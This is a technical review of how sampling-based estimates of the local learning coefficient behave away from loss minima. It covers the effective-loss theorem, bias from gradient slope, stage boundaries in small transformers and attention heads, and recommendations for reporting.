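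The proof assumes that the chains stay in a bounded region, that the model's probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, and that those probabilities stay above some positive constant. It also needs large minibatches, which Chen and Murfet call a weakness because SGLD normally uses small ones. tM must also lie between γ − 2/ε and γ. The lower limit is easy to meet with small steps, but the upper limit requires the restoring term to be stronger than the curvature everywhere in the region.

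The bound links the cutoff to the temperature. If t rises and γ stays the same, keeping the bound constant requires B to fall in proportion to 1/t and A to fall at least as fast as 1/t². Making A and B smaller generally means keeping more modes, so a colder sampler corresponds to a more detailed effective distribution. In this sense Chen and Murfet treat the inverse temperature as a setting for resolution. The theorem gives no formula for the threshold singular value, which depends on how A and B change as more modes are dropped.

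They expect a colder sampler to count the contribution of rarer bigrams to the model's complexity. That makes sense for patterns the network has already learned. Suppose one weight affects only a context that makes up a thousandth of the data and has two equally likely continuations. At the minimum its curvature is 0.00025, so with γ = 1 it contributes 0.004 to the estimate at t = 30 and 0.47 at t = 72,400. But if the network hasn't learned the pattern, as in the table, lowering the temperature makes the estimate worse.

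### Do real estimates meet the conditions?

Chen and Murfet compare the condition tM < γ with settings from recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. The table adds three other sets of published settings.

| Experiment | t | γ | M must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, from Chen and Murfet | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Two-layer language model, from Hoogland and colleagues | 22 | 100 | 4.6 |
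| Regression transformer, from Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Largest linear networks, from Lau and colleagues | 72,400 | 1 | 0.00001 |

Chen and Murfet found no measurements of curvature for large transformers. For comparison, they cite a trained ResNet with 270,000 weights whose largest curvature was about 150. They suggest that halving t and doubling γ would bring the limit to that order of magnitude. For Q they rely on training runs of language models with 7 and 70 billion weights, where the gradient norm stayed below 10 apart from rare spikes. They give no measured values of A or B, the two constants that express the insensitivity.

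If the condition tM < γ holds, then th < γ in every direction, and the quadratic formula limits each direction's contribution to less than 1/4. At the minimum of a bowl, the estimate is therefore less than half the LLC. With the Pythia settings, the two-weight example gives an estimate of 0.008 under the effective loss, although the LLC is 1. If the chains stay within 0.2 of the checkpoint, the theorem bounds the difference between the two estimates by about 0.04, which is five times the estimate itself. The actual difference is 0.00003.

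Almost all of the bound comes from its second term, which uses the largest difference between the two losses anywhere in the region. In this example the difference is 0.01v, which is zero at the checkpoint and nearly averages out over the samples. The condition tM < γ is also stricter than this example requires, because the proof treats all curvature as driving the two chains apart, although upward curvature brings them together. The estimates can therefore be insensitive to small modes far outside the theorem's conditions, as they are in the two-weight example at t = 100 and γ = 1. The effect the theorem describes does occur, but the theorem is weak evidence about real networks.

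### Late training, saddles and steep slopes

The argument works best for a network that has learned the large modes and has only a small gradient left. With a weak restoring term and λ = 100, the checkpoint's loss can be up to 0.45 above the loss at the nearby minimum before the error exceeds 10% at t = 22, but only 0.00014 above it at t = 72,400.

However, the height depends on all the unlearned modes together. Suppose a thousand unlearned patterns would each lower the loss by 0.001. At t = 22, each one lowers the estimate by 0.022, but together they lower it by 22. Language has a long tail of rare patterns, so the total could be large even if the sampler could not detect any of them individually.

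Chen and Murfet give a reason to expect a small B, but only for the special case where every dropped mode is an absolute bigram. They assume a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens and at least one bit of new information per token, and conclude that contexts longer than 33 tokens are enough when predicting a single token. Each absolute bigram needs its own continuation, so there can be at most about 65,000 of them. Under the same assumptions, they would make up only about two millionths of the text. Patterns that share a continuation, such as the many contexts that precede a comma, could make up far more of the text.

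The argument works well for some saddles. One example is a tiny linear network with the loss ½(uv − s)², where s is the strength of a pattern it has yet to learn. The origin is a saddle of this loss. Dropping the pattern leaves the loss ½u²v², which has a minimum at the origin and an LLC of 1/2 there. The two losses have equal gradients at the origin, where the original loss is s²/2 above its minimum. At t = 1,000, a pattern with s = 0.01 lowers the estimate by no more than about 0.05. With s = 1, the height alone contributes −500 to the estimate. A saddle therefore does little harm to the estimate if the remaining pattern is weak for the chosen temperature, provided the chain does not reach lower loss by another route.

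The bound is large on steep slopes. If the checkpoint is a critical point of the effective loss, the gradients of the two losses differ there by g, the whole gradient of the true loss, so A must be larger than ‖g‖. Q must also be at least ‖g‖. The first term of the bound is then larger than t²‖g‖²/γ, the full error of the standard estimator on a straight slope, so the theorem can never rule out that error.

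This excludes most of early training, when the network has not yet learned the large modes and the gradient towards them drives learning. Chen and Murfet argue that a network has little gradient towards fine distinctions until it has learned coarser ones. That could justify an estimate made during a pause between two stages, when the next set of patterns is still hard to learn, but not one made during the steep descent that follows.

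Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, provide indirect evidence that modes affect the sampler. They used SGLD to measure how the attention heads of Pythia-14M respond when a particular token becomes slightly more common after a particular context. They found 510 interpretable clusters of responses, which they explain in terms of modes. They expect the response to a mode to be close to zero early in training and to grow as the network develops structure for it. The weak early response would resemble insensitivity to unlearned modes, but a weak response in the attention heads does not imply that A or B is small.

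Gordon and colleagues also point out that nobody can observe the modes of real text directly, because computing them requires the true probability of every continuation. The effective loss of a language model is unavailable for the same reason. With synthetic data whose probabilities are known, researchers could compute the modes, choose the cutoff in advance, check whether each checkpoint is a minimum of the effective loss, and run the estimator on both losses with the same noise.

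### Reading the number as a finite-scale response

Cai takes the plainer position that an estimate away from a minimum is only a finite-scale response and need not be the LLC of anything. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the role of temperature without referring to modes. A larger t makes the estimate more local by keeping the samples closer to the checkpoint, but it slows exploration. If t is too small, the chain may cross into another basin.

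The blog post *Memorization-generalization in practice* proposes measuring the learning coefficient as a function of temperature. A commenter objects that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which cannot change the LLC. This is correct for the limit that defines the LLC. At a fixed t, however, the estimate depends on the shape of the loss at a height of roughly λ/t above the minimum, and this shape can vary with height. Measuring at several temperatures can therefore be informative, but it does not produce several LLCs of the same loss.

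*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) demonstrates the difference on data that lie on a flat surface with a Gaussian bump of adjustable height, so the geometry is known. In theory, even the smallest bump changes the learning coefficient abruptly. The estimates instead rose smoothly, moving away from the flat-surface value at a height of about 0.1 for a wide bump and 1.0 for a narrow one. The paper attributes the smooth change to the estimator and its thermal noise. This supports the idea that temperature limits resolution, but it also shows that an estimate can be far from the coefficient of the actual loss without any obvious sign of failure.

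An estimate at a finite scale can also have a clear meaning in itself. Carroll and colleagues compare the estimator to "expected sharpness", a learning-theory measure of how much random perturbations of the weights raise the loss on average. *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* reports that, in small networks, the loss at each temperature seemed to fluctuate as it would in a bowl whose number of stiff directions depended on the temperature. That number was directly related to how many training examples were near the decision boundary. In related work, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defines its response measurements at a fixed scale, with a chosen nβ and a Gaussian prior centred at a chosen w*, and takes no limit.

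This reading applies at every checkpoint, including those with negative estimates, and needs no assumptions about modes. But it does not explain why an estimate made on a slope should be related to degeneracy. The effective-loss reading offers an explanation, which is correct at a checkpoint like the one in the two-weight example. It also makes a riskier prediction that, if the data contain well-separated levels of detail, the estimate should stay roughly constant over a range of temperatures and then change when the next level starts to matter.

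*The generalization phase diagram*, a 2025 blog post by Dmitry Vaintrob that Chen and Murfet cite, illustrates such levels with an artificial task in which a program must recognize strings that begin with certain prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 letters, always answering "no" gives an error rate of 10%. Memorizing a single one-letter prefix lowers it to 9%, adding 100 two-letter prefixes lowers it to 8%, and reaching 7% takes another 10,000 three-letter prefixes. The complexity of the best program depends on the error one tolerates and rises steeply from one level to the next.

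*Memorization-generalization in practice* predicts that the learning coefficient of neural networks, at least in simple models, is mostly flat, with jumps between the flat stretches. According to *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, experiments on modular addition and linear regression agree with the predictions for those cases, but its author knew of no measurements for the other cases.

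Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of weights. It describes the samples as coming from an "effectively truncated posterior", an effect it says is not yet fully understood. The paper therefore compares checkpoints of a single model with fixed settings, on the hypothesis that the effect does not distort those comparisons. Ji and colleagues also measured curvature in Pythia-1B and found no plateau, at least in the quadratic part of the loss, that could single out one effective loss.

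## Judging estimates tracked across training

Most published estimates away from a minimum are points on a curve over training. Their error changes with the slope of the loss, which changes a great deal during training, so the error can distort the curve's shape. A constant error would shift the whole curve without changing its shape, and the curve could then be informative even if every value were wrong.

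A curve might support three claims:

- Timing: something about the network changed at around step 8,500.
- Ordering: the network is more degenerate at step 8,500 than it was at step 6,500.
- Value: the LLC at step 8,500 is 60.

A claim about timing requires a turning point that stays in place when the sampler settings change. A claim about ordering also requires the errors at the two checkpoints to differ by less than the true coefficients do. Suppose the nearby minima have LLCs of 60 and 50, and the losses at the checkpoints are higher than at those minima by 0.02 and 0.005. With a weak restoring term and t = nβ = 1,000, the estimates are 40 and 45, which reverses the true order. A claim about the coefficient's value requires the error itself to be small, so the checkpoint must be very close to a minimum.

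### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked two models. One is a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights, trained on text from the Pile. The other has about 50,000 weights and learns in-context linear regression. It sees inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function and predicts the next output.

For the language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with nβ ≈ 22 and γ = 100 (their settings table lists γ = 200). For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps, and their published step coefficients imply that nβ and γ were both about 67. They smoothed each curve, computed its rate of change against the logarithm of training time, and placed a stage boundary wherever that rate came close to zero. Then they looked for other changes in the network during each stage.

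| Stage | Training steps | LLC estimate | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | The model starts using token positions and learns common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Two second-layer heads learn to continue repeated sequences |
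| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Rises | Predictions approach zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | The model learns to use the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Many weights in the final normalization layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Falls | The collapse spreads to earlier normalization layers |

Both models also have a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes.

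Some changes in the language model happened close to the stage boundaries. Its predictions were nearest to the token-pair frequencies around the end of LM1, when their cross-entropy was within 0.3 of the lowest possible value. Removing the position information barely changed the loss before that boundary and increased it afterwards. Other changes were more gradual. The heads that later continue repeated sequences began to work together during LM2, before this had any effect on attention patterns or predictions.

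Hoogland and colleagues also checked how much the results depend on their method. The first four stages were the same in all five training runs of the language model, and all five regression runs had the same five stages. In the regression model, estimates repeated with new random seeds for the sampling had a standard deviation of only 4.2, averaged over training. The minibatch size had a negligible effect. They acknowledge that the stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the cutoff for "close to zero".

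They swept step size, temperature and restoring strength on final checkpoints, then checked the chosen settings on some earlier ones. This guards against obvious sampling failures, but it doesn't establish whether the boundaries would stay in place at another nβ or γ.

### Curves for single attention heads

Wang and colleagues studied the same language model one attention head at a time. Their sampler varies one head's weights and holds the rest of the network fixed, so each of the 16 heads has its own curve. They used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, with four chains of 200 steps and no burn-in.

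The curves started out similar and then separated by type of head. To classify the heads without using the curves, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and checked which predictions got worse. By the end of training, two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, two continued repeated sequences (induction heads), and the other 11 had memorized common token patterns. Clustering the curves gave largely the same groups. Memorizing heads with higher final estimates tended to have memorized more patterns.

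The clustering is suggestive, but each layer had only eight curves, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. The clusters carried over to three further training runs with a few mistakes, such as a head that attends to the previous token falling in the wrong group in one run.

The most convincing results are those where the curves led to a prediction. When Wang and colleagues computed the loss on computer code, the curves of the two induction heads separated, and the later one peaked several thousand steps after the other. Disabling each head in turn showed that they developed at different times, in the same order. Other curves suggested that some first-layer heads had stopped memorizing simple patterns and had begun to support second-layer heads. Blocking the first-layer heads' influence on a second-layer head that matches brackets showed that their interaction changed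 at about the predicted time.

Wang and colleagues say they have reason to believe that the order of the estimates is correct, for instance when comparing two heads, but they do not vouch for the values. For heads at the same checkpoint, the slope is a smaller problem than for the full model. A head's gradient is only part of the network's gradient, so the squared gradients of all 16 heads add up to at most the full squared gradient. On a straight slope, the settings lower a head's estimate by about 4.5 times its squared gradient.

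Wang and colleagues also ranked the heads by how much the loss rose when they replaced each head's activations with those from another input. The ranking by final estimate was very close to this one and similar to the ranking by Hessian trace. This agreement supports the ranking by estimate, although some agreement with the trace is expected because a strong restoring term makes the estimator behave like a measure of flatness.

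Comparisons between different kinds of components need more care. In a sweep over training checkpoints on synthetic bracket strings, Ji and colleagues used larger steps and a weaker restoring term for a single head than for the full model. In a flat direction, noise could spread a weight by about 0.06 in a head's chain and 0.03 in a full-model chain. Their averages also include the nominal burn-in, 100 of the 160 updates for a head. Differences between a head's estimate and the full model's therefore partly reflect the sampler settings.

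Wang and colleagues' results also show how sensitive the stage boundaries are. When they estimated full-model curves on a range of datasets, the fall during LM3 flattened out on many of them. On the others, it ran from step 5,500 to 8,000, compared with 6,500 to 8,500 in the original study. They think the likely cause is a small increase in nβ, from 23 to 30. They also found no LM3 stage in some of their training runs, whereas Hoogland and colleagues found it in all five of theirs. The fall in LM3 is therefore less reliable than it appeared from the original five runs.

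### Transient structure in regression transformers

Carroll and colleagues asked why a network sometimes learns a general solution and later abandons it. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on in-context linear regression, drawing the linear functions, or tasks, from a fixed set of M. A network can memorize the M tasks or use ridge regression, a standard method that also works on new tasks. They trained 24 networks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 plus one network with unlimited tasks.

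For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose as the network specialized. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff: ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so the network learns it first and later replaces it with the more complex memorizing solution.

Their main evidence comes from estimates at the end of training. The estimate for memorizing networks increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the transient behavior began. This claim is about which value is larger, and the slope is a smaller concern here because all but two of the networks had trained to convergence. However, the estimates for memorizing networks unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32, and the chains for the final checkpoints of low-M networks, which represent the memorizing solution, had not fully converged.

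The curves over training are less clear. For the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimate spiked near the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as the explanation predicts, but for the larger ones the spike was weaker or absent. The estimates for every network also fell late in training, possibly because the weights collapsed as they did in LR3 and LR4, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could hide the transition. Every run used the same sampler settings, so the differences between curves did not come from retuning.

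Another part of Carroll and colleagues' study shows a good way to read such curves. They reduced the networks' outputs over training to a few principal components and saw trajectories turn towards ridge regression and then away. Random walks can produce similar turns in such plots, so they interpret the turns only because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

### How a shrinking gradient imitates growing complexity

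The gap between a checkpoint's loss and the minimum loss, multiplied by t, lowers its estimate. As training reduces the checkpoint's loss, this gap shrinks and the estimate rises, even if the geometry does not change.

We can vary the slope in one direction of the earlier bowl, which has 100 directions of curvature 1 and an LLC of 50, again with a weak restoring term.

| Slope at the checkpoint | Height above the floor | Estimate at t = 1,000 | Estimate at t = 500 |
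|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 45 | 47.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 50 | 50 |

At t = 1,000, the estimate rises tenfold, as if the number of constrained directions in the network had grown from 10 to 100. No value in the column is negative, so none looks wrong.

The same effect can produce apparent stages in training. Under gradient descent in a bowl, the height above the floor decays exponentially, so the estimate plotted against the logarithm of training time is flat at first, rises, and then levels off. If the bowl has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, gradient descent takes about 100 times as long in the flatter direction. With t = 1,000 and a checkpoint that starts 0.02 above the floor in each direction, the estimate starts at 10, rises to a plateau at 30, and later rises to 50. A search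 for plateaus would place a boundary between two stages of growing complexity, even though the bowl never changed.

In this example, the loss drops at the same two times, and the estimate is the loss curve turned upside down and multiplied by 1,000. The change in the estimate between two checkpoints is t times the change in the average sampled loss, minus t times the change in the checkpoint's loss. A first check on any published curve is to plot these two parts separately, which shows how much each contributed to a rise. For Cai's MNIST networks, the estimate rose by about 120 between epochs 40 and 100 because the checkpoint's loss fell by 0.053 while the average sampled loss fell by only 0.041. This doesn't settle the underlying cause, because the floor may have moved too.

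The slope's effect on the estimate depends on the study's settings. For Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the straight-slope error is about −4.7‖g‖², where g is the gradient, so a drop in the gradient's length from 2 to 0.5 would raise the estimate by about 18. For their regression model, the error is about −67‖g‖², and the same drop would raise the estimate by about 250. Curvature would reduce both figures. The slope can therefore distort the regression curve much more than the language-model curve.

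### Telling the two apart

A shrinking slope and a real increase in complexity should affect several measurements differently. These predictions are inferences from the quadratic formulas, and no study has tested them together.

| Measurement | Only the slope shrinks | Complexity grows |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the network's own outputs as labels | Stays level | Rises |
| Size of the rise after halving t, weak restoring term | About half | About the same |
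| nβ‖g‖² divided by tr(H)/2 | Falls from a substantial value | Can stay far below 1 |
| Variance estimate | Stays level or falls | Rises |

The cleanest test is to use the network's own outputs as labels, as Furman and Lau did for deep linear networks, because this removes the slope. In a language model, the checkpoint's predicted probabilities would replace the actual next tokens. If the estimate still rises during a stage, a shrinking slope cannot be the reason. The test measures a slightly different property, which is how precisely the weights determine what the network currently computes, whether or not that fits the data.

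Changing the temperature is easier because it needs no new loss. In the bowl example, the false rise is 45 at t = 1,000 and 22.5 at t = 500. A real increase from 10 constrained directions to 100, measured at exact minima, would raise the estimate by 45 at both values of t. With a strong restoring term, halving t reduces the slope's contribution to a quarter and the curvature's to a half, so the two are harder to separate.

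If the standard estimate rises while the variance estimate falls, as in the early training of Cai's MNIST networks, a shrinking slope is the likely cause.

A falling estimate is also informative, because a shrinking gradient can't produce one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks that memorize modular addition and only much later learn to generalize. Averaged over 100 training runs, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and validation accuracy climbed steeply. A shrinking gradient could account for some of the initial rise.

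A growing gradient could still lower the estimate, and so could a flattening of the stiff directions when the restoring term is strong. In the grokking study, the Hessian trace rose and fell with the estimate until the networks had learned to generalize, so flattening could explain the changes up to then. Afterwards, the trace rose while the estimate kept falling, which flattening would not explain. The regression model of Hoogland and colleagues showed the same pattern from about step 120,000.

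The opposite disagreement is harder to interpret. Between about steps 20,000 and 40,000 in the regression model, the trace fell while the estimate rose. Hoogland and colleagues attribute such differences to the trace's dependence on the stiffest directions, which means it does not reflect finer forms of degeneracy. But a shrinking gradient would also raise the estimate while the trace fell. Measuring the gradient at those checkpoints would help decide between the two explanations.

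### How far agreement with other evidence goes

Hoogland and colleagues defend these curves by arguing that the turning points coincide with changes that other methods detect. This is a good argument because their measures of behavior and attention do not use the sampler, so they do not share its errors. The same boundary-finding method applied to the Hessian found only one of the four boundaries in the regression model, so not every curve has turning points in the right places. In the language model, the loss curve does not clearly show the boundaries, so the estimate's curve cannot just be the loss curve turned upside down.

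This is good evidence that the curve's timing is right, but weaker evidence that the curve measures degeneracy, because learning a new skill also changes the gradient. The loss typically steepens while a network acquires a skill and flattens afterward, so a curve that responded only to the slope would also turn at about the right times. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the estimate detects the changes better than the gradient norm does.

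The match between stages and changes could also partly be coincidence. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages first and then searched for changes in each one. They could choose from many measures, several changes lasted for most of a stage, and they describe the agreement as rough. A stronger test would repeat the analysis on new training runs, with the measures and the allowed difference in timing fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues' experiment on the bracket-matching head comes closer to such a test, because the curves gave them an idea of what to look for.

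The strongest evidence for ordering is the collapse of the normalization weights in LR3 and LR4. As those weights go to zero, the output becomes insensitive to many other weights, which is what degeneracy means. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the estimate. This independent evidence concerns degeneracy itself as well as when something changed.

The grokking study derives a formula for its networks in which the LLC after generalization is proportional to the hidden width and increases linearly with the modulus. The estimates at the final checkpoints followed both trends, which supports comparisons between trained networks but does not validate estimates from the steep part of training. *Almost Bayesian* relates the LLC to how far SGD moves the weights, but only near critical points, and notes that the relation need not hold early in training, when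 the gradient dominates.

Hoogland and colleagues also cite the 2023 study of a toy model of superposition as evidence that the estimator is reliable throughout training, but that study's negative estimates make it weak evidence.

None of this supports a claim about the LLC's actual value, and neither does getting similar estimates across runs. Every run may have a similar slope at the same stage, which could bias the estimates by a similar amount. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports an estimate of 28.4 ± 5.7 for the first phase across 25 training runs. This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but the LLC could still differ from 28.4.

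The language-model estimates may also contain numerical errors. Wang and colleagues report that the largest Hessian eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training. With a step size of 0.001 and nβ = 30, the quadratic model predicts that a full-model chain is stable only for curvatures below about 133. Their Hessian-rank calculation used only three data samples, which could greatly exaggerate the largest eigenvalue, and the chains may move to less steep regions. But if the full loss has curvatures near 5,000, the sampler cannot measure those directions correctly.

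### What to report

Readers need the following information to judge a curve.

1. Give nβ‖∇L_n(w*)‖² and tr(H)/2 at each checkpoint. If the restoring term is strong, also plot t²‖g‖²/γ next to the curve, since it has the same units as the estimate.
2. Show loss traces from every stage and from both sides of each claimed boundary. Include the burn-in and a line at the reference loss.
3. State the share of samples with a lower loss than the checkpoint. A large share is a warning, but a small one is not proof of accuracy, especially when the LLC is large.
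4. Say how many chains were removed at each checkpoint and by what rule, and give the averages with and without them.
5. Repeat the estimates at several values of γ and nβ. Cai's repeats at four restoring radii are a good model for γ. For a claimed stage, the repeats should include several checkpoints around each boundary.
6. Publish the signed estimates, including the negative ones, and show the individual points behind any smoothed curve. Setting negative values to zero or using a logarithmic vertical axis would hide them.
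7. Report a second statistic, such as the variance estimate from the same chains or the Hessian trace. Say where it disagrees with the main curve.
8. List every sampler setting, whether the average includes the burn-in, and any settings that differ between components or checkpoints.

The repeats need not take much compute. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU hours for the main curve of their two-layer language model, but only about two TPU hours for each additional training run, where they ran fewer chains.
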